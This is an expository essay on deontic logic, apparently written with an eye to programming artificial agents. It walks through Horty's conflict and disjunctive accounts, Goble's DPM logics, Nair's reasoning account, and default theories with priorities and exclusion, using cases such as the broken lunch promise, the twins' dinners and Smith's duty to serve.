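| Marked as applying today? | Yes, as triggered but overridden | Yes, as a reason that is not strong | Yes, p:M is true | Yes, as a losing argument |
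| Derivable as a pro tanto duty? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Able to change what comes next? | No | With an added rule | With an added rule | Not through O(M) |

In the logics of Giordani and of Faroldi and Protopopescu, the promise principle applies to next week's lunch only if the premises also include a general rule such as "if P, then Basic(M)" or "if P, then p:M".

Of the added rules in the last row, the one in the justification logic would work better. In Giordani's language, one could write "if Basic(M) and Final(not M), then Final(call the friend)". But no reason in Giordani's models can support something impossible, so once lunchtime has passed, Basic(M) becomes false and the rule no longer applies. An agent that had not yet called would have to remember that it once had a reason to go. In the justification logic, p can still support M after the lunch, so a rule that mentions p:M would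 still apply in the evening. Faroldi and Protopopescu do not propose such a rule, and they leave open whether someone who stops to help the biker has a duty to let the friend know.

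## What follows when neither duty outranks the other?

The lunch case has a clear verdict because someone ranked the rescue above the promise. Horty's 2003 paper also considers a case with no such ranking. An agent has promised each of two twins a private dinner tonight. The promises are equally important, and there is time for only one dinner. Let T1 be dinner with the first twin and T2 dinner with the second. Both duties are triggered and neither overrides the other, so in Horty's terms both are binding. The agent can't do whatever follows from the binding duties, because they are inconsistent with each other and everything follows from an inconsistent set.

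### Some consistent subset, or every one?

Horty's two rules for such cases both begin by finding the maximal consistent subsets of the binding duties. Each is a set of binding duties that the agent can carry out together in the circumstances, but could not if any other binding duty were added. The twins case has two such subsets, {T1} and {T2}.

- On the conflict account, O(A) holds if at least one maximal consistent subset entails A.
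- On the disjunctive account, O(A) holds only if every maximal consistent subset entails A.

O is the all-things-considered ought here. The two accounts give these results:

| The agent ... | Entailed by {T1}? | Entailed by {T2}? | Conflict account | Disjunctive account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dines with Twin 1 | Yes | No | Ought | No ought |
| dines with Twin 2 | No | Yes | Ought | No ought |
| dines with one or the other | Yes | Yes | Ought | Ought |
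| dines with both | No | No | No ought | No ought |
| sets fire to the restaurant | No | No | No ought | No ought |

The conflict account goes back to van Fraassen's 1973 logic of moral dilemmas. Nair points out that Horty's system, without its machinery for comparing reasons, is equivalent to van Fraassen's theory. The account avoids explosion because the agent never draws a conclusion from both subsets at once, but it gives up agglomeration and the no-conflict axiom for final oughts. For example, {T2} entails that the agent does not dine with Twin 1, so O(T1) and O(not T1) both hold.

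The disjunctive account keeps closure, agglomeration and the no-conflict axiom, since conclusions that follow from every subset can be combined without contradiction. Alan Donagan stated this answer to moral conflicts in 1984, and David Brink defended it in a 1994 paper.

Suppose the agent dines with Twin 1. On the conflict account, it has done one thing it ought to have done and failed to do another. O(T2) remains unmet, and a rule for apologies could use that fact. On the disjunctive account, the agent ought only to have dined with one twin or the other, and it did, so the verdict does not distinguish Twin 2 from someone who never received a promise.

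However, an agent could easily lose track of the unmet ought. If it runs the procedure again after dinner, T1 is a settled fact and T2 is no longer possible. The procedure then excludes {T2} and no longer derives O(T2), even on the conflict account. To notice that it has let Twin 2 down, the agent must compare what it did with a stored copy of the earlier verdict.

### Why outweighing every rival is not enough

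Horty agrees that the disjunctive answer is coherent, but objects that Brink's procedure does not produce it. On the view that Brink calls traditional, a final ought is a pro tanto ought that outweighs all its competitors. Neither T1 nor T2 outweighs the other, so neither qualifies. "Dine with one of them" does not qualify either, because the agent never promised that and it was not among the pro tanto oughts. Under this procedure, the agent may therefore stay at home.

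Goble's *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* uses a case from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus to show how bad it would be if neither duty were final. Twins are in mortal danger, and a rescuer can save only one. If the rescuer has no final duty to save either twin, going home to watch television would be permissible.

Brink could reply that pro tanto duties extend to whatever they entail, a principle he recommends. The promise to Twin 1 would then also create a pro tanto duty to dine with one twin or the other. No duty competes with that one, so it would become final.

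This repairs the twins case but not a slightly larger one from Nair. Sally has promised to meet Tom for lunch, Jack for coffee and Ann for dinner. The promises are equally important, and she has time for any two but not all three. Presumably she ought to keep two, but closure yields only a duty to keep at least one. Brink's procedure also produces too many duties. No single promise rules out any other, so none has a competitor to outweigh, and all three become final oughts. Goble finds the same fault in cases of this form, where the traditional view prevents conflicts between pairs of final oughts but allows conflicts among three.

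Sally's maximal consistent subsets are lunch and coffee, lunch and dinner, and coffee and dinner. Each entails that she keeps at least two promises, so the disjunctive account correctly makes that her duty. Letting pro tanto duties agglomerate when they are compatible would also give this result, but it is less simple and, together with closure, leads to explosion. Sally has this duty although she never promised anyone "at least two". Nair therefore rejects the common assumption that whenever someone ought to do something, part of the explanation is a reason for doing that very thing.

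### When one promise is slightly stronger

Suppose it is Twin 1's birthday, and this ranks T1 above T2. T1 now overrides T2, so T2 is no longer binding. The only maximal consistent subset is {T1}, so both accounts yield O(T1) and O(not T2). As in the pond case, neither yields a final ought for the outranked promise.

The conflict account therefore leaves an unmet ought after a tie but not after an override. This makes it hard to use the account to explain apologies. Twin 2 received the same promise and is just as disappointed whether or not it is Twin 1's birthday. If Ross is right that someone who justifiably breaks a promise should still make it up to the friend, the agent owes Twin 2 something in both cases.

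Rankings can also fail to have an effect when they should. Suppose Sally's lunch is more important than the coffee, and the coffee is more important than the dinner. She should keep the lunch and the coffee. But in Horty's 2003 system, one duty overrides another only if the agent cannot satisfy both, and Sally can satisfy any two. So no duty is overridden, the subsets are the same as before, and she satisfies the disjunctive account even if she skips the lunch. Goble uses cases with this structure to argue that a theory needs some way for a group of duties to outweigh another duty.

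In another of Goble's examples, Brown has missions to Amsterdam, Barcelona and Copenhagen, in descending order of importance. He can combine Amsterdam with Copenhagen, but cannot combine Barcelona with either. One would expect him to go to Amsterdam and Copenhagen. On the traditional view, Barcelona outweighs Copenhagen, so he has no final duty to go to Copenhagen, even though Amsterdam has already ruled out Barcelona. Horty's 2003 definition has the same result, because it lets a duty override others even when something stronger has overridden it. An agent that followed either approach would drop a duty it could fulfil.

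### Smith's duty to serve

Reasoning from maximal consistent subsets works better when the duties are compatible. Smith can satisfy both his legal duty (F or S) and his religious one (not F), so there is one maximal consistent subset, {F or S, not F}, which entails S. On both accounts, Smith therefore ought to serve.

This conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to avoid conflicts by giving each source of duties its own operator. As Goble points out, neither the law nor Smith's religion alone requires him to serve, so the conclusion needs an ought that draws on both sources.

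Horty's rule lies between a ban on agglomeration and the explosive rule that combines all compatible duties. The agent may combine only duties that the programmer entered and that belong to the same consistent subset, and it derives consequences only after combining them. In the twins case, {T1} entails "dine with Twin 1 or set fire to the restaurant". Because this is a derived consequence and not a duty the programmer entered, the agent can't combine it with the duty to dine with Twin 2, so no duty to set the fire follows.

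Nair observes that several other logics share this structure, including one by Paul McNamara in which only what an agent "basically" ought to do agglomerates. Giordani's distinction between combined and derived reasons works much the same way. Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan instead impose an order on the proof. Strasser and colleagues describe this system as having one phase for combining duties and a later phase for weakening them, with a different operator for each. Van der Torre and Tan concede that this is intuitively rather strange.

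The rule also means that not every argument that looks like Smith's is good. Suppose the law required him to fight or to fight at sea. Since fighting at sea is a way of fighting, this amounts to a duty to fight, which is incompatible with his religious duty. The two duties fall into separate subsets, and it does not follow that he ought to fight at sea. This is clearly the right answer, but it means that one can't check the inference by its outward form alone. Nair notes, in formal terms, that replacing a simple sentence with a complex one can turn a good inference into a bad one.

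### Goble's conflict-tolerant logics

Horty's rule requires someone to enter a list of duties. Goble has tried to get similar results from a logic with only one kind of ought, O, and rules that apply equally to premises and conclusions.

An early attempt, which Goble calls P, ranks possible worlds from better to worse but relaxes the conditions that the standard logic places on the ranking. P tolerates conflicts, but without agglomeration it can't derive Smith's duty to serve. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (Goble 2004) then uses several rankings at once, one for each normative standard. This allows for two senses of "ought", one in which at least one standard requires an act and one in which all of them do. These senses closely parallel Horty's two accounts, but Smith's argument fails in both senses because no single standard requires him to serve.

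*Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009) finds several existing logics unsatisfactory and offers a replacement. This belongs to the DPM family, Goble's logics that limit closure to duties without a contrary duty. Write P(A) for "there is no duty against A", the premise that closure from O(A) requires. The versions differ over agglomeration:

- DPM.1 allows it without restriction. The twins case then yields a duty to dine with both twins, so "ought implies can" has to go.
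- DPM.2 lets O(A) and O(B) yield O(A and B) only given P(A and B). It keeps "ought implies can" and yields no duty to dine with both.

In DPM.2, Smith's argument needs the extra premise that he has no duty against serving without fighting. With this premise, he can combine his two duties into "serve and don't fight" and infer that he ought to serve.

In the twins case, O(T1) and O(T2) both stand, as on the conflict account, but "dine with one or the other" does not follow from them. To derive it, the user has to add P(T1) or P(T2). Adding P(T1) allows the step from O(T1) to O(T1 or T2), but it also allows the step to O(not T2), which contradicts P(T2). The user can therefore add either permission but not both. A program that added both would contain a contradiction, from which everything follows.

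Either permission leads to the same disjunction, though, so in principle the user needn't choose. Strasser and colleagues automate this with logics that extend DPM.1 and a variant of DPM.2 by assuming that there are as few conflicts as the premises allow. They chose their method of minimising conflicts partly because it lets the agent derive O(T1 or T2) from two incompatible duties. When the premises contain no conflict, the logics yield the same conclusions as standard deontic logic. However, the logics are not monotonic, because a new duty can reveal a conflict and undo an earlier conclusion.

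The DPM logics also pass stricter tests than avoiding full explosion, in which a conflict makes everything obligatory. For example, they don't imply that a conflict makes every act either obligatory or forbidden. If they did, the agent's double booking would leave it with either a duty to whistle or a duty not to.

### Reasoning from duties without knowing their source

Nair thinks looking for a deontic logic that handles all this is a mistake, because any strict one that keeps both Smith's argument and closure will explode, given monotonicity and cut. DPM avoids this by treating Smith's argument as incomplete. Nair replies that the argument seems complete as it stands, and that good reasoning often goes beyond what its premises guarantee. If a reliable witness says that John smokes, it is reasonable to believe it without assuming that reliable witnesses are always right.

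Nair's alternative has two parts. The first explains what makes an ought true by applying the conflict account to good reasons, meaning reasons that no stronger incompatible reason defeats. An outranked promise therefore does not count here either. The second part explains how to reason when one knows some oughts but not the reasons behind them. Nair proposes reasoning as if there were a good reason for each thing that ought to be done according to the premises. O(B) then follows if some maximal consistent subset of those things entails B.

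The second part is necessary because the conflict account alone does not support Smith's argument. Suppose an agent has just two reasons, one for dining with Twin 1 and one against. Three oughts are then true: to dine with Twin 1, not to dine with Twin 1, and to dine with Twin 1 or commit arson. The last two have the same form as Smith's duties, yet it is false that the agent ought to commit arson, so an inference of Smith's form can lead from truths to a falsehood. Nair still regards such an inference as good reasoning and compares it to planning, with the oughts one starts from as goals and the oughts one infers as only steps towards a goal.

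Conclusions cannot always be reused as premises, so the cut rule fails. From O(T1) and O(not T1), the duties to dine and not to dine with Twin 1, the agent may infer O(T1 or arson), but may not then treat this as a premise. A program can easily violate this restriction by accident, for example if it saves its conclusions in the same database as its original duties. On the next run, "dine with Twin 1 or commit arson" counts as a premise. Because it is compatible with not dining with Twin 1, the agent combines the two duties and concludes that it ought to commit arson.

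Nair also describes a variant that makes the saved conclusion harmless by ignoring any premise whose truth the other premises already ensure. This variant is therefore nonmonotonic. O(T1) ensures O(T1 or arson), so the agent disregards the latter and does not derive an obligation to commit arson.

But the variant gives a worse answer when Smith also comes from a military family and family loyalty obliges him to fight. This duty makes "Smith ought to fight or serve" true, so the variant leaves out the legal duty and doesn't imply that he ought to serve. Nair thinks this conclusion should still follow, since serving is part of one of Smith's two incompatible plans. He prefers the original account for this reason and because it is simpler.

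Goble objected in 2005 that an account of this general kind explains only why Smith's argument appears valid. Nair answers that we are sure that Smith reasons well, whereas the validity of his argument was the logicians' explanation of this. They disagree partly over the word "logic", since Nair accepts that the account is a deontic logic in a looser sense that covers any suitably similar formal system. A programmer can leave that question open but needs to record where each duty came from. Smith's legal duty to fight or serve and the spurious duty to dine or commit arson have the same form, and each accompanies a duty that entails it, but a law imposed the first and the agent inferred the second.

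## How do Horty's defaults turn conflicting reasons into a decision?

A program is less likely to confuse the duties its programmer entered with those it inferred if the two take different forms. In Horty's later system, the entered duties are defaults, the agent's conclusions are ordinary sentences, and no step of reasoning turns a sentence into a default. Horty presented the system in *Reasons as Defaults* (*Philosophers' Imprint*, 2007) and developed it into a book with the same title (Oxford University Press, 2012).

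Horty wanted to replace a popular account of reasons, in which they have weights and the heavier side wins. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) apply that account to a case similar to the lunch case, in which someone on the way to lunch with Emma finds another friend, Max, drowning in a canal. Weighing gives the right answer there, but "weight" is a metaphor, and Horty objects that it leaves open what the agent weighs, how the agent weighs it, and how the result determines what the agent ought to do.

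The idea of weighing reasons leaves gaps that matter in harder cases. An agent needs to weigh two reasons only if it can't do both things they support, and whether it can may depend on further reasons, for instance about the available transport. An agent that weighs too early might decide that it ought to do both, and then infer that it can, since "ought" implies "can". Nair and Horty call this mistake "wishful thinking", a name they take from the logician Richmond Thomason. Other reasons don't weigh against anything. Suppose Eric says that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael says that Eric can't tell birds from other objects. Rachael's remark removes the reason to believe Eric, but it is no evidence that Tweety isn't a bird, so there are no opposing reasons to weigh.

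### Reiter's defaults, with a ranking added

Horty's system grew out of the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980. Andersen and Rendsvig explain in *Believing in Default Rules* that a Reiter default has three parts, A, C and B. If the agent believes A, and C is consistent with its beliefs, it should believe B too. Horty needs only the "normal" defaults, in which C and B are the same, and writes them A → B.

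This seems circular because the agent's beliefs determine which defaults it may apply, and the defaults it applies affect what it believes. Reiter solves this by testing complete sets of beliefs. He uses a candidate set for all the consistency checks, and if the facts, logic and defaults then generate exactly that set, it is an extension, meaning a stable set of beliefs that an ideal reasoner could settle on.

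Horty's default theories have three components:

- W, the facts the agent takes for granted.
- D, the defaults.
- A priority ordering on D, where d < d′ means that d′ is the stronger default.

The ordering is transitive, and no default outranks itself. It need not rank every pair, because two promises may be equally strong, as with the twins, or two reasons may have no common basis for comparison. Nair and Horty illustrate the second case with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother.

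If no default ranks above another, Horty's extensions are exactly Reiter's. Andersen and Rendsvig report that every extension is still one of Reiter's when there is a ranking and finitely many defaults. In a finite theory, a ranking can therefore only eliminate outcomes that the unranked defaults allow.

### Four candidate decisions at the pond

In the lunch case, W contains P, N and "not both M and R". D contains a promise default, P → M, and a higher-ranked rescue default, N → R.

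Any subset of D is a scenario, meaning a choice of defaults to rely on. Four definitions determine whether the choice is a good one. Relative to a scenario S, a default is

- *triggered* if W and the conclusions of S together entail its premise;
- *conflicted* if W and the conclusions of S together entail the negation of its conclusion;
- *defeated* if there is a stronger triggered default whose conclusion, together with W, entails the negation of its conclusion;
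- *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. An extension is the set of all statements entailed by W together with the conclusions of the defaults in a proper scenario.

The lunch theory has two defaults and so four scenarios. Both defaults are triggered in all four, because P and N are facts.

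| The agent relies on | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither default | none | promise | rescue | No |
| the promise default | rescue | promise | none | No |
| the rescue default | promise | promise | rescue | Yes |
| both defaults | both | promise | none | No |

Only the third row passes. The extension contains R. It also contains "not M", because W rules out doing both. The agent therefore ought to rescue the child and miss lunch.

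Whether a default is conflicted depends on what the agent has already settled on, not on how strong the defaults are. In the second row, the rescue default is conflicted only because the agent has settled on lunch. If conflict were the only test, lunch would be as good a decision as the rescue. Defeat does depend on strength, but not on what the agent has settled on, so the promise default is defeated in every row.

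This result depends on how defeat is defined. In the lecture slides *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty requires the stronger default's conclusion to contradict the weaker one's without help from W. That is enough for penguins, since "flies" and "does not fly" are contradictory. But meeting a friend and rescuing a child are logically compatible, so on the lecture's version the rescue default would not defeat the promise default, the second row would also be proper, and the ranking would have no effect. The 2012 book includes W in the test. Anyone who programs the system for moral conflicts needs the book's version, because most conflicts between duties come from circumstances rather than logic.

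### Facts the agent has to work out

Now suppose that N is not in W, and the agent has to infer it from a third default, the one about people thrashing about in deep water. The rescue default is triggered only once the agent relies on this third default, and it then defeats the promise default as before. The only proper scenario contains the thrashing default and the rescue default. Unlike Horty's 2003 system, this one uses the same definitions for beliefs and duties.

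The order in which defaults are triggered doesn't matter either, because the method tests complete scenarios. The promise default is triggered from the start, while the rescue default is triggered only once N has been derived. A program that adopted each default as soon as it was triggered would commit to going to the restaurant before it had inferred that a child was in danger.

Andersen and Rendsvig object that a default has no influence if the agent cannot establish its premise. In their example, you and your aunt Petunia are the only guests invited to a relative's wedding. If she goes, you have a reason to go because you enjoy her company, and if she doesn't, you have a reason to go because otherwise nobody will be there. You don't know her plans, so neither default is triggered and Horty's system gives no advice, even though you clearly should accept the invitation.

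Their own system treats an unused default as a belief of the form "if A, then B", which yields the right answer about the wedding but also produces some rash beliefs. For example, the agent infers from "if you strike a match, it lights" that a wet match would light too, until someone adds a default for wet matches. Drawing no conclusion about the wedding seems to me the wrong kind of caution for an agent that must act under uncertainty, but a programmer can repair a known gap like this by adding a default whose premise is "Petunia goes or she doesn't".

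### More than one proper scenario, or none

The standard example of an unresolved conflict is the Nixon Diamond. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and neither default has priority over the other. If the agent relies on the Quaker default, the Republican default is conflicted, and only the Quaker default is binding. The reverse holds if the agent relies on the Republican default. Both scenarios are proper, so Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. The twins example likewise has one extension for each dinner.

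In his lecture, Horty considers three responses. The agent can pick an extension arbitrarily, accept whatever at least one extension contains, or accept only what all of them contain. For beliefs, Horty calls the second response crazy, because the agent would believe that Nixon both is and isn't a pacifist. For oughts, the second response is a respectable position, the conflict account from 2003. The third response corresponds to the disjunctive account. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which applies Horty's definitions to artificial agents, swaps the names of these two accounts.

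Every extension contains the facts in W, so both accounts, read literally, make those facts obligatory. If W includes the fact that a child is drowning, then it ought to be the case that a child is drowning. A program that uses either account should therefore derive the agent's duties only from sentences about what the agent can still do.

The third response also has a weakness when the extensions support the same conclusion for different reasons. Horty imagines a listener whose parents have half a million dollars each. The listener's brother says that he will inherit their father's money and the listener will inherit their mother's. Their sister says that she will inherit their mother's money and the listener will inherit their father's. One extension contains the brother's claims and the other contains the sister's, and in both the listener inherits half a million dollars. But the siblings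 contradict each other, and if both are wrong, a listener who has put down a deposit on a yacht will lose the deposit.

In an example of Prakken's, by contrast, the shared conclusion looks safe. Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland but has a Norwegian name, and presumably likes ice skating whether Dutch or Norwegian. Horty leaves open how to tell safe shared conclusions from unsafe ones. The worry is less serious for the twins, because two conflicting reports can both be false, but both promises were made, so "dine with one of them" has solid support.

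Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's book, doubts that either account is enough for an agent that has to plan. The agent needs a specific plan, and what all the extensions share may not amount to one. So it has to choose between the extensions, and a choice between dinners should not be arbitrary if one would be better.

Some theories have no proper scenario. Suppose one default supports A unconditionally, and a stronger one leads from A to "not A". If the agent relies on neither, the first is binding and should have been included. If it relies on only the first, the second is triggered and defeats it. If it relies on only the second, nothing triggers that default, and relying on both is contradictory. Horty mentions restricting which defaults a programmer may write, borrowing methods from theories of truth, or accepting that some theories have no proper scenario. The last option is risky in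 a program that uses the disjunctive account, because if there are no extensions, every sentence is trivially in all of them, and everything is obligatory again. Andersen and Rendsvig's system always has at least one consistent set of beliefs if the facts are consistent.

### Defaults that rank other defaults

So far the ranking has been fixed in advance. Nair and Horty list several possible sources for it. A rule about penguins is more specific than one about birds, a meteorologist is more reliable about rain than a passer-by, and a colonel has more authority than a major. People also argue about rankings, giving reasons to take one reason more seriously than another.

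Horty's variable-priority theories express the ranking of defaults in the agent's language, so a default can have a conclusion such as "d1 < d2". W contains the rules that make < a strict ordering, so the agent cannot consistently accept both "d1 < d2" and "d2 < d1". To test a scenario, the agent derives the rankings entailed by W and the scenario's conclusions, then uses them to judge which defaults are defeated. A scenario must therefore be proper under the ranking it supports.

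A legal case that goes back to Thomas Gordon's work in 1993 shows how this works. A lender has taken possession of a ship as security for a debt but has filed no documents. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, possession is enough to protect the lender's claim. Under the Ship Mortgage Act, it isn't. The Code is the later law, but the Act is federal and so the higher one. This gives four defaults:

1. Possession → the claim is protected.
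2. Possession without documents → the claim is not protected.
3. The Code is later → default 2 < default 1.
4. The Act is higher → default 1 < default 2.

One proper scenario contains defaults 1 and 3, and the other contains defaults 2 and 4. The conflict between the laws has become a conflict between principles for ranking them. A fifth default resolves it by giving higher authority priority over recency (default 3 < default 4). Any scenario that includes default 5 and relies on default 3 then fails, because default 4 is triggered, outranks default 3 and contradicts it. The only proper scenario now contains defaults 2, 4 and 5, so the lender's claim is not protected.

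The same device handles reasons that only weaken or strengthen other reasons. Suppose Eric says that Tweety is a bird and Susan, looking from the same distance, says that Tweety isn't. If Rachael reports that Eric has poor eyesight, a default can rank his statement below Susan's without discarding it. In the lunch case, "rescues outrank appointments" could itself be a default, with exceptions for when the swimmer is only stranded or the friend is waiting for urgent medicine.

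Horty's account does not specify which rankings the agent should start from. Thomason points out that nobody has a good theory of how a rational agent would learn defaults, partly because it is hard to distinguish evidence against a default from an exception to it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a practical approach in which a learning agent acquires its defaults and their ranking from a moral judge's corrections.

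### Switching a reason off

Horty still listed exclusion as an open problem in *Defaults with priorities* (2007). *Reasons as Defaults*, published the same year, solves it by treating exclusion as an extreme loss of priority. A default ranked below a fixed threshold cannot be triggered. Since defaults can rank other defaults, one default can exclude another by ranking it below the threshold.

In Horty's example, an agent sees an object that looks red. One default leads from "it looks red" to "it is red". Drug 1 makes everything look red, so a second default leads from "I have taken Drug 1" to "the first default is below the threshold". An agent that has taken only Drug 1 therefore draws no conclusion about the colour. If a reliable friend instead said that the object isn't red, that would override the first default, and the agent would conclude "it is not red". Drug 2 is an antidote to Drug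 1, so a third default leads from "I have taken Drug 2" to "the second default is below the threshold". An agent that has taken both drugs can again conclude that the object is red.

The practical counterpart is Colin's dilemma, from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Colin is considering a private school for his son. The school offers a good education, which favours sending him, but doing so might undermine support for public education. Colin has promised his wife to consider only reasons that concern their son's interests. The promise favours neither choice, but it lowers the default about public education below the threshold. Nothing then conflicts with the default about a good education, so Colin ought to send his son.

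A lunch promise extracted by threats works the same way. A default that mentions the threat pushes this particular promise below the threshold, and leaves next week's promise alone. The extension then contains neither M nor "not M", so the agent is free to go or stay away. After the rescue, by contrast, the extension contains "not M". (Whether the losing promise still counts as a reason in either case is a separate question.)

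Horty later gave up the threshold because it cannot exclude a default without also excluding every weaker one, since the ordering is transitive. For example, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel tells the soldier to ignore the major. The soldier should presumably obey the captain. But a captain's orders rank below a major's, so the threshold excludes both and leaves the soldier with neither order to follow.

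The replacement is a predicate, Out(d), which means that default d is excluded. A default can be triggered only if the agent's facts and accepted conclusions don't entail that it is excluded. The colonel's order excludes the major's order but not the captain's. In other cases, the side effect of excluding lower-ranked defaults is welcome. For example, if a mathematician is too unreliable to trust, one should not trust a less reliable colleague either. In such cases, the programmer can add a rule to W that whatever ranks below an excluded default is also excluded.

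It is less clear whether a weak reason should be able to exclude a strong one. John Pollock, who introduced the distinction between overriding and undercutting, thought it should not. Horty allows it because the two reasons concern different questions. Eric is talking about Tweety, while Rachael is talking about Eric. Yet a captain should not be able to cancel a major's order by telling soldiers to ignore it. Horty tentatively suggests protecting such orders by adding "and this order is not out" (meaning not excluded) to their conclusions. The captain's instruction then contradicts the major's stronger order, which overrides it. A machine that takes instructions from several people would need this protection, because otherwise the least trusted of them could switch off its most important rule.

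Exclusion also introduces new cases in which a theory has no proper scenario. If a sensor reports that it is faulty, trusting the report gives the agent a reason to disregard the report, and disregarding it removes that reason. Nair and Horty discuss a person who says he is unreliable, and acknowledge that Pollock's theory covers such cases while Horty's doesn't.

### Repairs to the simple definitions

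Horty calls the above definitions of defeat and proper scenario preliminary. They work for most ordinary examples, and the book uses them nearly throughout, but both need correction.

The first fault is that a scenario can support itself. Suppose W is empty and the only default is A → A. If the agent relies on this default, its conclusion A supplies its own premise, so the default is triggered and binding. The scenario then passes the test, even though the agent has no reason to believe A. Similarly, a robot with the defaults "if there is an alarm, there is a fire" and "if there is a fire, there is an alarm" could conclude that there is a fire without having heard anything.

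To prevent this, Horty requires that the agent be able to build the scenario in stages. The agent starts with no defaults. At each stage it takes the defaults that the previous stage triggers, leaving out any that are conflicted or defeated in the final scenario. The scenario is proper only if the defaults collected this way are exactly the ones it contains. With A → A, nothing is ever triggered, so the set of collected defaults stays empty. In the thrashing case, the first stage adds the thrashing default and the second adds the rescue default. The promise default is never added, because the agent judges defeat by the final scenario.

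The second fault is that defeat compares defaults one at a time, as overriding did in Horty's 2003 system. Sally may therefore still skip lunch, the most important of her three promises, and keep only coffee and dinner.

On Horty's revised definition, a group of triggered defaults can defeat another default if three conditions hold:

1. Every member of the group is stronger than the default in question.
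2. The agent can add the group to its scenario without contradiction, if necessary by dropping defaults weaker than every member of the group.
3. The result, together with W, entails the negation of the default's conclusion.

Lunch and coffee together now defeat dinner, and in the only proper scenario Sally keeps those two promises. The revision also helps Brown, who had dropped the mission to Copenhagen because of one to Barcelona that he couldn't carry out anyway. Barcelona no longer defeats Copenhagen, because Brown would have to add Barcelona to a scenario containing the stronger Amsterdam mission, which he may not drop, so he goes to Amsterdam and Copenhagen.

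Defaults can also permit wishful thinking. Suppose "not both M and R" is the conclusion of a default about travel times instead of a fact in W. The simple definition then allows three proper scenarios, and in one of them the agent relies on both duties and concludes that the travel estimate must be wrong. Under the revised definition, only the scenario with the rescue and the travel estimate is proper, but the programmer has to rank the travel default above both duties. If it is unranked, the wishful scenario is still proper. Ranking estimates against duties is an odd task, and Thomason considers the interaction between such different kinds of default poorly understood.

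Neither definition lets weak reasons combine to beat a strong one. Nair and Horty illustrate this with Max, who would rather skip a distant relative's wedding because it falls at a bad time. Seeing his aunt Olive or his aunt Petunia alone would not be reason enough to go, but seeing both would be. Both definitions require every member of a defeating group to be stronger than what it defeats. The inconvenience outranks the reason to see either aunt, so Max stays at home on both definitions. Treating reasons as weights on a scale handles this case better than ranking them.

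The programmer can add a further default for the two aunts together and rank it above the inconvenience. Its strength is surely related to the strengths of the separate reasons, but it can't be found by simply adding them. Two symptoms may each be a reason to give a drug but together indicate a different disease, for which the drug is wrong. Nair and Horty know of no successful account of how reasons combine. Until there is one, someone has to enter each combination that matters by hand, and ten reasons on the same side have 1,013 combinations of two or more.

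## Does a defeated reason keep any force in Horty's system?

Once the agent at the pond chooses the rescue, its extension contains the fact that it made a promise, but nothing to show that the promise favoured going to lunch. Horty still classes the promise as a reason, because he defines reasons in terms of defaults rather than extensions.

### Defeated reasons and excluded reasons

For Horty, A is a reason for B in a scenario if the scenario triggers a default A → B, and a good reason if the default is also binding. The pond scenario triggers the promise default because P is true, and the default stays triggered when the rescue default defeats it. So the promise is still a reason to go to lunch, but not a good one in this scenario.

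Whether a defeated reason keeps any force depends on exactly how "reason" is defined. In his review of Horty's book, Thomason describes reasons as the premises of the defaults that the agent has used. The agent at the pond has not used the promise default, so by this definition it would have no reason to go to lunch. A programmer who followed the review and stored only the defaults in the final scenario would have no record of the promise as a reason.

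A promise made under threat, by contrast, is not a reason at all, because its default is excluded and so not triggered. The agent has no duty to go to lunch in either case, but has a reason to go only when the promise is defeated by the rescue.

The same distinction applies to reasons for excluding other reasons. Rachael has said that Eric can't tell birds from other objects, which excludes his report that Tweety is a bird. Nair and Horty consider two replies from Susan. She might say that Rachael is unreliable, which excludes Rachael's remark. Or, if she is more reliable than Rachael, she might say that Eric is good at recognising birds, which overrides it. The agent can trust Eric again after either reply, but the first leaves the agent with no reason to disregard him, while the second leaves a defeated reason.

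A defeated reason of this kind has no effect on Eric's report. Exclusion depends on the agent's facts and accepted conclusions, and a defeated default adds nothing to them.

### Dancy's holism

The difference between defeat and exclusion matters for a dispute about whether ethics has general principles. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason for the opposite. He uses holism to argue for particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on general principles. A principle would have to pick out a feature that always counts the same way, and if holism is true, we cannot expect to find one.

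Overriding does not support holism. At the pond, the promise is still a reason to go to lunch, just as it is on any other day, and only the outcome differs. Dancy needs a case in which a feature stops supporting what it normally supports, and his example is about colour. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy insists that it is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even an outweighed one.

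Horty's system can model the case in two ways. The simpler theory has one default from "it looks red" to "it is red" and a stronger one from "it looks red and I have taken the drug" to "it is blue". The agent reaches the right conclusion, but the appearance is still a reason for "red", though a defeated one, and Dancy denies that it is a reason at all. The other theory adds a default from "I have taken the drug" to "the default about red is excluded". The appearance is then no reason for "red", as Dancy wanted.

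Horty bases his reply on this. The second theory agrees with holism, because whether an appearance is a reason depends on what else is true. But the theory consists entirely of general defaults, which the agent uses to work out what counts as a reason in each case. Holism is therefore compatible with principles, provided that a principle can be a default and need not count in every case. Parent finds further support for holism in duties that arise only when someone breaks another duty, though he departs from Horty when more than two norms conflict.

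Dancy could object that in the model, the reason for "blue" is the appearance together with the drug, whereas he says that the appearance itself becomes the reason. He could also doubt that anyone can list in advance everything that might stop a promise from counting. Horty's reply shows that holism and principles are compatible, but it doesn't show that a finite set of defaults is enough for morality. Thomason describes Horty's position as more moderate than Dancy's. A programmer has to work with a finite list in any case, so the practical question is how often the agent will meet an exclusion that nobody entered.

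### A defeated default can still defeat others

A defeated reason to do something may still have an effect, unlike a defeated reason to exclude something. On Horty's simple definition, a default must be triggered to defeat another, but it needn't be binding, so it can defeat weaker defaults even when a stronger one has defeated it.

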